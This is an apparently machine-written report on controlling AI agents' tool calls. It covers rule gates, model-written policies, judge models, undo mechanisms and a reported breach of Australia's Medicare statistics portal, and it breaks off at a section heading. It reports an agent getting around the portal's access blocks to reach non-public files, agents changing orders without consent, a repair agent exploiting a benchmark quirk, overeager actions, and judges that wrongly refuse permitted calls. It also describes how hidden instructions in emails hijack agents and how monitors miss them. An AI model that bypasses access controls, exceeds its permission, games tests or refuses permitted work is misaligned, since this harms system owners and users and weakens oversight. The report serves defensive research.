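| Gate | Rejections | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
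| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though it was as consistent as the others. A consistent rule repeats its errors, which makes them easier to find, but only if someone checks for them. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 12-point gain in success to the cancellation gate. However, removing that gate from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points, so a smaller set might have done better.

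### Where gates failed to help

A rejection doesn't tell the agent how to finish the job. In one task GPT-4o mini kept proposing forbidden calls and failed all five runs. With GPT-5.2, three tasks in which the gates intervened went worse than before. In the benchmark's retail section, a set of gates lowered the score from 40 to 37 out of 64. The shop's tools already block most forbidden changes, and a bug in one gate rejected corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. On a separate benchmark of multi-step tool use, a gate that checked for calls to non-existent tools found none in 200 tasks.

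Reddy and colleagues conclude from these results that gates raise success only when the tools accept forbidden calls, the database contains the facts that decide the rule, and agents tend to break it. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gates have not yet been tested on unseen tasks. They also did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested that option on other tasks. An instruction to stop and ask before certain changes cut GPT-5.4's violations from 18.3% to 5.2% of tasks, but success fell from 95.7% to 79.1%.

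*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) independently tested gates on the same airline tasks, using rules that a model derived from the policy. The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Success on a single run rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance, but the gain in solving a task two, three or four times in a row was larger and statistically significant. With a second model, Llama 3.3, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%.

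Their retail result complicates Reddy and colleagues' explanation. Success did not improve there either (52.4% without the gate, 50.2% with it), but violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes. The agent had often changed orders without the customer's agreement. Neither the tools nor the score had detected this, so a shop that looked only at the score would conclude that it did not need the gate.

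Yu and colleagues also measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. In the banking tasks the gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero. With no attack present, success on ordinary tasks fell in all four workplaces:

| Workplace | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office files and email | 87.5% | 65.0% |
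| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The drops in travel and banking are small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. The rules mostly block sending anything to an address, channel or link that the user did not name. In the Slack tasks, the agent often has to find these by reading and then use them to do its legitimate work. The depot agent has much the same problem, because the storekeeper tells it to deal with the mail, and the details are in the mail. Checking against the depot's own supplier list, as the ordering rule does, avoids most of this problem for orders, but it would do little for a return to an address that the depot has never used.

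### What a fixed rule cannot settle

A rule can use only the facts its author gives it access to, and some of those facts are unreliable. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that figure as an argument of the call, so a manipulated model can pass the test by writing 0.95. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Even so, their gate once let an agent delete file 1 when the user had asked it to delete file 11, because the gate matched the file to the "1" in a numbered list in the request.

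A second gap is that checking each call separately can miss a limit that several calls exceed together. Uchibeke concedes that the Open Agent Passport has this problem with small transfers, although the example passport sets a daily cap of $25,000. The depot's rule deals with it by keeping a running total. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further with FORGE, a monitor that records messages, calls, results and the possible dependencies between them, so that a rule can refer to anything that happened earlier. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised successful runs from 52 to 88 out of 90, though on only six selected τ²-bench tasks.

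A call can also satisfy every rule and be wrong. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, Yu and colleagues' agent reacted to the hidden instructions by paying someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. With Llama 3.3 this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the simulated customers $41,250. The depot's rule would likewise approve 200 sets of the wrong brake pads at the right price, or a large order when the shelves are full. Adding a stock check would prevent the second mistake. To prevent the first, the rule would need to check which vehicles the unit runs, and that may not be in any database it can read.

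Somebody has to write the rules, and small mistakes are easy to make. *Understanding Cedar policies*, Amazon Web Services' guide to its Cedar rule language, gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to $500. The example's code allows amounts under $500, so it would stop John from processing a refund of exactly $500.

Some errors come from the policy's wording. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. Both the rule a model wrote for Yu and colleagues and the rule in their hand-written comparison set blocked upgrades too. The policy also requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. A human clerk can leave that question open, but whoever writes a fixed rule has to choose an answer. The unguarded agent broke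 the policy in 36.8% of its changes if one "yes" is enough, and in 66.3% if it is not.

Correct rules also go out of date. If the depot renews a contract at a 15% higher price and nobody updates the table, the rule denies every order for that part, which is at least a visible failure. If the depot drops a supplier and nobody takes it off the list, the rule keeps allowing orders to that supplier, with no visible sign of a problem. Models can write some of the rules, but that creates other problems.

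### Where to put the check

An organisation can check the same rule in three positions, and the information available for the check differs in each. A gateway is a separate program on the network between the agent and its tools. AWS made one generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It checks every request that passes through it against the customer's policies before the request reaches the tool. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such systems, code on the agent's side cannot bypass the gateway if the network sends all tool traffic through it, and calls fail instead of going unchecked if the gateway breaks down. But the gateway may lack the context of the agent's reasoning.

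A check inside the runtime has more of that context. The hook in Anthropic's software kit for building agents receives the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier. The hook's code can allow or block the call, change its arguments, or add information for the model. The Open Agent Passport also checks calls from a hook in the runtime, and its protection depends on the runtime calling that hook every time. An attacker who controls the runtime can skip the check.

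The operating system can also do the checking, since it handles almost everything a program does. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces an agent's policies at that level, including on actions that tool-call checks miss. The system slows the work by 1.9% to 8.4%. Ordinary operating-system restrictions return errors that confuse the agent, so ActPlane instead returns an explanation the agent can act on.

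Rules at this level cannot easily take account of what an action means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this the semantic gap. An organisation writes its policy in terms of refunds or orders, but the operating system deals in files, programs and connections. The operating system can stop the depot agent from connecting to an unknown computer, but it would have great trouble telling an order for 200 brake pads from one for 2,000.

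| Position | Which actions it can check | What it knows about them |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Only requests sent through it | The full content of the request, but less about the session |
| Runtime | Calls that the runtime itself hands to tools | Tool, arguments and session |
| Operating system | Most actions on the machine | Files, programs and connections, mixed with activity unrelated to the agent |

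In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared these positions by running a fixed set of actions through real products while a separate sensor recorded what happened. No single position covered every action, and the position that covered the most had the least information about each one. The researchers recommend combining positions, such as a check in the runtime with monitoring in the operating system. Their tests measured only whether an action reached a check, so a call that reached a badly written rule still counted as checked.

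The depot would need all three. The ordering rule can run at a gateway in front of the purchasing system, because it needs only the order and the depot's records. A rule that withdraws the release tool once the agent has read outside mail depends on the session's history, so it belongs in the runtime. The operating system can limit the agent's machine to connections with the servers its four tools use.

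## Rules written or judged by a model

The depot's ordering rule works because somebody knew in advance which suppliers, prices and quantities were acceptable. Nobody can know in advance which actions will be acceptable for an assistant that takes any request. In an example from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), making a payment is right when the task is "refund the person who sent me money last week", but it is theft when the task is "summarize my inbox". A rule that covers both tasks must either allow the theft or block the refund.

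Sapien, from four researchers at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task. Ordinary code then enforces that policy on every tool call.

### A policy for one task

The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common faults and corrects it. The agent starts work and reads outside material only after the policy is corrected.

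Suppose the storekeeper asks the depot agent to order 200 sets of brake pads at the price in the latest email from Harlow Motors, an invented supplier. In a simplified form of Sapien's notation, the policy could read:

```
read_mail()@mail . place_order(supplier="Harlow Motors",
    item="brake pads", quantity=200,
    unit_price=PREDICATE(harlow_price))
```

The full stop means "then", and `@mail` stores what the mail tool returned. `harlow_price` is a short Python function, also written by the model, that tests whether the proposed price appears in a message from Harlow. The enforcer tracks the agent's progress through this sequence. It refuses an order that comes before the agent has read the mail, an order to another firm, an order for 2,000 sets, and any release of a shipment, since the policy doesn't include that tool. Hidden text in a stranger's email may persuade the agent to try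 all of these, but it arrives too late to change the policy. A false price in a forged Harlow email would still pass, so the depot should keep its fixed limit on contract prices.

Some requests can't be turned into rules until the agent has read something. For "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves part of the policy blank, and the model fills it in with further rules once the agent has fetched the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the list, as if its text were part of the request. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the list. But "deal with the morning's supplier mail" delegates the task to anyone who can email the depot, so an attacker's email could shape the new rules.

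Code also can't test whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A policy can instead ask a model a yes/no question, giving it only the texts it has to compare. A hostile text may fool this model, but the policy's fixed rules, such as those on the recipient, still apply.

### What Sapien stopped

Tiffany and colleagues used a harsher security test than the ordinary attack success rate, which can be low just because the model ignores a planted instruction. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and looked for any sequence of calls allowed by the policy that would reach the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every yes/no check by a model, and that every hole filled from the attacker's text would permit anything.

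Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. A simpler policy, which only lists the tools allowed for the task, ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the simple list ruled out 32%. The list did worse there because the attacks misuse tools that the task needs.

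More than 80% of the attacks that remained on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually on the content the agent produced. Content is hard to check with fixed rules. For example, one goal that Tiffany and colleagues set for attackers on Toolathlon was to change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interviews. The agent is supposed to write that file, and no fixed test can tell which verdict is true. Most of the other successful attacks on AgentDojo used reading tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. On Toolathlon, the rest exploited loose policies, such as one that fixed a new file's folder but not its name.

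The policies slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. Agents with Sapien finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without it, and their success rate on Toolathlon was within 4% of that of unrestricted agents. The failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the policy writer had not seen. One policy was written for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

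The larger drawback is the added time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy alone took 43 to 100 seconds, so a storekeeper who only wanted a stock figure would spend most of the wait on the policy being written.

### Why refusals go back to the agent

When Sapien refuses a call, it sends the agent the argument that failed and the code of the test it failed. Tiffany and colleagues chose not to involve the user, because that would shift the work of enforcement onto a person. The message can help an honest agent find another way when the policy is too strict, and it may bring a misled agent back to the original task.

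People are also poor at judging an agent's requests when the requests come often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In a test Anthropic commissioned for the article, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures come from the company that sells the automatic check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so careful owners might do better.

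The depot's risk register assumed that the dispatch officer catches three out of four bad releases. If the officer did no better than these testers, the yearly chance of a successful attack would be about 35%, compared with 39% with no officer. The likelihood score would stay at 3 and the residual score at 15. An officer who approves a few releases a day should be more alert than a programmer clicking through dozens of commands, but the depot would have to measure that.

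A refusal works better when it gives a reason. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint with refusals that only reported that the call had not run. It used fixed rules that people had reviewed. When refusals gave reasons, agents repeated blocked calls less often, and four of five models completed more tasks.

How well an agent recovers from a refusal depends on whether it has another way to complete the task. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused about two calls per task, and the agent got past 84% of these refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it refused 54 calls in 388 runs, and an allowed call followed in only 17 cases. Most of those refusals blocked the one step the task required, such as changing a payment amount, so the agent repeated itself or gave up. These runs contained no attacks, so many of the refusals were probably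 mistakes.

Returning refusals also gives a hijacked agent more attempts. This doesn't matter much for fixed code, which refuses the same call every time, and Sapien's security test already let the attacker know the policy. The risk is greater when a model is the judge, because it may answer a reworded command differently. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

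### Three other jobs for the model

VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) developed at Google, has a model write the policy as program code before the agent goes into service. An organisation states a rule in plain language, for example that the agent may not email outsiders. The model writes a function that enforces the rule and a list of conditions that the function must meet. If the rule is ambiguous, the model asks the user, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. Automatic tests then run the function, and a program verifier tries to prove that it always meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model corrects the code. While the agent works, a model reads its activity and fills in the function's inputs, and the function determines whether each action is allowed.

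*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model at run time only to extract facts. It describes each proposed call by a set of facts, each with a short list of possible values. Code supplies most of them, such as whether the tool sends data outward. A model supplies the few that depend on language, such as whether an address came from the user, came from untrusted text or was invented by the agent. ActGov then applies fixed rules to these facts to decide on the call. A model drafted the rules before deployment, a solver searched them for combinations of facts that would break stated safety conditions, and people reviewed them.

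*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which relies on a decision model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a set question instead of writing text. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 turned τ²-bench's airline policy into 86 yes/no questions, such as whether the user asked to cancel, and wrote code to check everything that the booking records can settle. An answer counts as "no" only if the decision model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the answers or the code show a violation, the agent gets the reason and may revise its call. After two revisions, the next proposal runs without a check, so JevAct can delay a persistent agent but not stop it.

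| System and test | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard, Agent Security Bench, four models | 50–64% → 0% | 42–89% → 57–85%, under attack | No figure |
| ActGov, AgentDojo, four models | 3–7% → 0% | 65–88% → 61–76%, no attack | No figure |
| ActGov, AgentDyn, four models | 4–11% → under 1% | 47–77% → 43–67%, no attack | No figure |
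| JevAct, τ²-bench airline, six models | No attacks in the test | 36–74% → 44–76%, solved three times out of three | About $0.0016 per task for the judge |

VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero, but Miculicich and colleagues got the same result by simply asking a model whether each action complied. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard (57% to 85%, against 40% to 68%). When the team added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark does not measure what the proof adds.

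They also compared five responses to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no task complete. Warning the agent without blocking the call let 11.9% of attacks through. Blocking the call and explaining why gave the best result, stopping every attack with 63.3% of tasks complete.

ActGov's drawback is clearest with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from third parties. ActGov cut attack success by 8 points and task success by 17. Its rules also transfer poorly between benchmarks. The same model completed 10% of AgentDyn's tasks with rules developed on AgentDojo, against 60% with rules developed on AgentDyn. ActGov therefore suits an agent with a known set of jobs, but doesn't replace Sapien for an assistant that takes any request.

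In JevAct's airline tests, the number of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of the six models and fell for two. In τ²-bench's telephone support tasks, where a separate check looks for agents that give up too early, all eight models improved, by 17 points on average. That gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

In a replay of 260 airline calls, the judge caught 32 of 101 wrong calls and flagged only 2 of 159 correct ones. The strict 5% threshold keeps false refusals rare but lets most errors through. Another 42 wrong calls failed none of the questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer wanted.

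### When a model guards another model

Hidden instructions that can mislead the agent's model may also mislead the model that guards it. The designs reduce this danger by limiting what the guarding model reads or what it can decide.

The models that write VeriGuard's code and Sapien's policies work before any hostile text arrives, except when Sapien's must fill a gap in a policy from outside material, which an attacker may have written. Otherwise the danger is ordinary mistakes, which are common. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), 60% of the model-written policies that should have restricted access by ownership lacked that condition, and 44% of those that should have checked a record's status lacked that check. A rule for "the assigned nurse" could become a rule for every nurse and still compile. VeriGuard's proof can miss a missing condition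 because a model also writes the conditions that the proof uses, and Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to check them. Nobody reviews Sapien's policies, although a bad one lasts for only one task.

VeriGuard and ActGov are more exposed while the agent works, because a model then reads material that may include text from an attacker. If the model wrongly labelled a false returns address as coming from the storekeeper, a rule that trusts the storekeeper's addresses would allow the crate's release. ActGov limits the damage by allowing only preset values for each fact and by fixing the task's permitted tools separately. The model could still mislabel an address, but it couldn't add the release tool to a task that doesn't need it.

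JevAct's judge reads the whole conversation, including tool results, and a doubtful answer counts in the agent's favour, so an attacker would only have to keep the probability of "yes" above 5%. The system is meant to catch an agent's own mistakes, and its tests do not show that it resists attack.

Claude Code's judge sees the least information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the software gives the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and all tool results. Text from a hostile web page therefore never reaches the judge, and the agent can't argue for its own call. The judge was also better at spotting overeager actions without the extra text. But because it doesn't see tool results, it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

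This judge let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In these cases it usually recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared code history. Outside testers at Apollo Research also attacked the judge, and its miss rate on their attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, none of 720 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the judge switched on. That result is weak evidence of the judge's effect, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

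Judges also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave eight judges the same operations with and without valid permission, such as a refund before and after someone withdrew the authority to make it. Two judges were right on all 160 cases. Three others approved between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones, and another approved 58 forbidden operations. Whether a judge is safe to use therefore depends heavily on the model.

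### How false refusals add up

Claude Code's judge first makes a quick decision. In a sample of employees' work, this step wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second check of the blocked calls cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase because false refusals accumulate over a long task.

If a judge wrongly refuses a share *p* of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in *n* such calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses *p* = 0.4%. The last two columns estimate how often a false refusal would end the task if the agent recovered from 84% of refusals, as on Toolathlon, or 31%, as on AgentDojo.

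| Calls checked in one task | At least one false refusal | Task fails, 84% recovery | Task fails, 31% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 33% | 6% | 24% |
| 200 | 55% | 12% | 42% |
| 500 | 87% | 27% | 75% |

At the quick decision's rate of 8.5%, 20 calls would bring an 83% chance of at least one false refusal. The recovery rates come from Sapien's refusals and may not hold for another system, but the comparison shows that recovery matters as much as the error rate. At 0.4%, a 200-call task produces less than one false refusal on average, so the depot could send refused shipment releases to the dispatch officer without wearing the officer out.

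The assumption that wrongful refusals are independent is weak, because a faulty policy refuses the same legitimate call every time, and trying again doesn't help. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), models chose the permissions for each task in advance. Between 11% and 21% of tasks, depending on the model, lacked at least one permission they needed. In those tasks the agent must ask the user or fail, however few calls it makes.

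Some refusals happen only because the model's answer is unusable. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model for a detailed written review, its answers were unusable in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. Each unusable answer blocked the operation, so a count of blocked attacks would have made this judge look strict. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable, though some were still wrong.

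Adding a second judge can greatly increase refusals. On 1,215 access requests, Jing and colleagues' best judge wrongly approved one. A second judge with a veto removed that error but also blocked 171 of the 767 lawful requests. The depot might accept that trade-off for shipment releases, which are few and hard to reverse, but not for stock queries.

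## Checks after an action, and the Medicare portal breach

Some wrong calls pass every pre-action check, such as an order at the depot for the wrong brake pads at the right price. Post-action checks deal with these calls after they run. Software can screen a tool's result before the model reads it, compare a system's new state with the intended one, or undo the action. People or software can review the logs later.

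Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for relying more on these checks. The GoEX runtime, built mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, runs an agent's action first and then asks the user to judge the outcome. Patil and colleagues argue that people find it hard to check code by reading it, and that looking at what the code did is often easier. They compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Acting first is tolerable only if the user can reverse the action or accept the worst that it could do, so GoEX offers two protections, called undo and damage confinement.

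### Screening a result before the model reads it

Screening happens after a tool runs and before the model chooses its next call. It can keep an attacker's instructions from reaching the model, and secrets from reaching a model hosted by an outside company.

How well a check after an action works depends on the form of the result. The depot's stock query should return a whole number, so a few lines of code can reject anything else, which stops anyone from using that tool to pass hidden text to the agent. An email is free text, and as David C pointed out, filtering it for suspicious phrases does little.

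The depot could instead use a separate program to extract the supplier, part number, quantity and price from each email and pass only those four fields to the agent. An attacker could still get a false price to the agent, but not a paragraph of instructions. But the agent could no longer answer suppliers' unusual questions, which is one reason the depot bought it.

To protect secrets, Patil and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive details in the text with dummy values before the model receives it. The runtime keeps the real access keys on the user's device and supplies them only when it runs the call. The depot could similarly replace suppliers' bank details in tool results with labels.

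Screening can also reveal signs that an agent has reached something it shouldn't have. If a stock query returns a list of passwords, for example, the runtime can stop the session before the next call.

### Comparing the result with the intention

A tool's reply is weak evidence that the tool did the right thing. The purchasing system may return "order placed" before it has finished, or place the order twice. To compare states, software reads the record directly from the purchasing system and checks it against the order that passed the pre-action check. If the storekeeper approved 200 sets and the system shows two orders for 200, the software reports the difference while the supplier can still cancel one of them.

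Looking only at the new order would miss side effects, such as an unrelated order that the agent cancelled in the process. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, puts an agent in charge of a live application and introduces faults on a schedule, without telling the agent when one begins. It then measures whether the faulty service recovers, whether users have fewer problems and, to catch side effects, whether the repair has caused trouble elsewhere.

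The comparison requires a clear statement of what the result should be. The depot has one for an order, but "deal with the morning's supplier mail" doesn't specify one. The comparison can also miss a wrong process that leads to the right result, as when the shop agents that Yu and colleagues tested changed orders without the customer's agreement. And it covers only what is recorded, so if somebody packed the wrong parts in a crate, the depot's records would still match.

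Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback comes late, further work builds on the mistake. At the depot, for example, the accounts office might pay the duplicate invoice, and the storekeeper might promise the extra parts to another unit.

### Undoing an action

GoEX has two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, the model writes a second operation that reverses the original, for example by deleting a row that the original added. GoEX tests both operations in an isolated container before the user relies on them. Copying the whole database for the test would take a lot of resources, so the model writes a minimal copy instead, and the test's reliability depends on how well that copy matches the database.

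The other way is for the runtime to leave the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back, which most databases already support. The database guarantees that the change can be reversed, but the work runs more slowly and other users may have to wait. GoEX offers the same choice for files through Git, the version-control system that programmers use to return to earlier versions of their code.

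Actions on outside services are harder to reverse because the runtime doesn't control those services. GoEX keeps a table that pairs each action with its reverse. When the agent uses a new action, the model proposes a reversal, and the runtime records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee and aim to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". That is reasonable for a chat message, but one mistake may be too many for a payment or a shipment of parts. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know are reversible. Patil and colleagues give no figures for how often the reversals succeed.

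For the depot's four tools, with invented details, the position would be:

| Tool | Can the depot undo the call? | What an undo leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier mail | The call changes nothing that needs reversing | Hidden instructions may already have affected the agent, so the depot has to end the session |
| Look up stock | The call changes nothing | Nothing |
| Place an order | Yes, until the supplier ships the goods | After that, the depot pays for a return |
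| Release a shipment | Yes, until the lorry leaves | After that, the depot can only try to recall it, and a thief at a false address will not send it back |

The depot can also allow time for an undo by keeping the agent's releases provisional until the lorries load at four o'clock. The dispatch officer can cancel any of them before then. This copies GoEX's provisional database changes and has the same drawback of delay, so an urgent part would have to wait unless the officer releases it early.

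For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the damage in advance. For example, a user might let an agent read mail but not send it. GoEX also gives the agent access keys only for services that the user's request mentions, which it finds by a simple text search. The search is crude, so a request that ended "and leave the bank alone" could still give the agent the bank's key because it contains the word "bank".

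A limit on amounts works better for the depot. If the agent can release at most £20,000 of parts a day and somebody checks the releases every morning, an attacker can steal about one day's worth. With a check every 30 days, the possible loss is £600,000. The limit and the frequency of review therefore have to be set together.

### Undo in a working system

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a system that repairs faults in cloud services and can undo its own changes. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, and a third tries to repair it. Only the repair agent and an undo program may change anything, and they never work at the same time.

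Each repair attempt goes through these steps:

1. The system records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system measures how severe the fault now is.
4. If the severity is no higher than at the start, the change stays. Otherwise, the undo program restores the recorded state.

Severity is a weighted sum, μ = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*, where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. A total outage counts as infinitely severe. In one example, an attempt to install a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system undoes the attempt and the severity returns to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the system keeps the change.

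Chen and colleagues use this rule to prove that the severity after any finished attempt is never higher than when the fault was first detected. Each attempt either ends with severity no higher than at its start or returns the system to the state it was in at the start, so severity cannot rise from one attempt to the next.

The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. It also counts only finished attempts, so it leaves out the rise from 12 to 18 in the middle of a repair, which other agents don't see but customers might notice. It doesn't cover unrelated faults that occur during the repair, which *SRE-Marathon* includes on purpose. A change that corrupted data without setting off an alert would leave the severity unchanged, so the system would keep the change.

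The undo program does not use a language model. It keeps a list of the changes to each part of the system and reverses them, starting with the latest. The system refuses commands that cannot be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it. After each repair, the system checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether every component is running properly. The agent stops when all three checks pass or after nine retries.

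Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little when the agent started from the state left by its last attempt. Undoing that attempt first made retries much more effective and saved time. STRATUS solved more of the 13 problems than the best competing agent, which solved 6, but it was much slower than that agent's average of 223 seconds. Thirteen problems are too few to measure the gain precisely.

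The result on a second benchmark, ITBench, is less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. Chen and colleagues found that in eight ITBench problems STRATUS had exploited a quirk of the test, in which the simulated fault vanished when the affected program restarted. They accept that restarting may not fix a lasting fault in a real system. If all eight are among the nine it solved, only one of the nine was a real repair.

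Undo suits cloud platforms because many of them already store a description of how the system should look and keep adjusting the system to match. Restoring an old state mostly means restoring the old description. A depot has more changes inside applications and more effects on outside systems, which Chen and colleagues concede are harder to reverse.

There is little evidence from daily use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, reports only benchmark results for STRATUS, but lists other repair and diagnosis agents that companies already run in production. One of them, DualLane, still had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. Every production figure in the survey comes from the company that built the agent, and no outsider has replicated any of them.

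### Reviewing the logs

Of the four checks, only log review still works weeks later. Jin and colleagues' runtime logs decisions and calls, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes tools that also record the agent's reasoning, its plans and whether a safety check intervened. Investigators need these records because an agent's mistake may come from something it read, which the state of the system alone will not show. In organisations that use these tools, software often tries to recover by itself first, then an AI system investigates, and if that fails the software alerts a person.

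An agent's log records what the agent requested and received, while the system at the other end keeps its own log of what happened there. The organisations holding the two logs may never compare them. Patil and colleagues suggest that agents should identify their sessions to the services they use, so that a service can trace all the actions from one session and perhaps roll them back.

A log is also useless until somebody reads it. The depot could plant false releases and time how long its reviewers take to find them, much as it could test its dispatch officer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took about 54 days to find out.

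### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers can look up totals such as the scheme's spending on a type of treatment. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Its task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

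The portal blocked some of the information the agent requested, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files.

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, uses these messages to reconstruct events up to mid-September. The table below, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, adds the public announcement and counts days from the breach.

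| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, 4–5am | 0 | The agent breaches the portal |
| Wednesday 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42am | 83 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12pm | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
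| Monday 14 September | 87 | The security team starts to check whether the weakness is real |
| Tuesday 15 September | 88 | The team confirms it, and Services Australia reports it to the national cyber security centre |
| About Saturday 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and the government's cyber and AI safety officials have been told |
| Thursday 24 September | 97 | The government announces the breach |

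Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which is correct in the United States. It happened at 4am on 19 June in Canberra, which was 11am on 18 June in California. OpenAI sent its email on 9 September Californian time, which was 10 September in Australia. The email therefore came 83 days after the breach by either country's dates. Counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email wrongly gives 84.

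OpenAI had a chance to raise the breach sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI's security team had already documented the breach when they met, but it is unclear whether Altman knew of it.

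### What the agent reached

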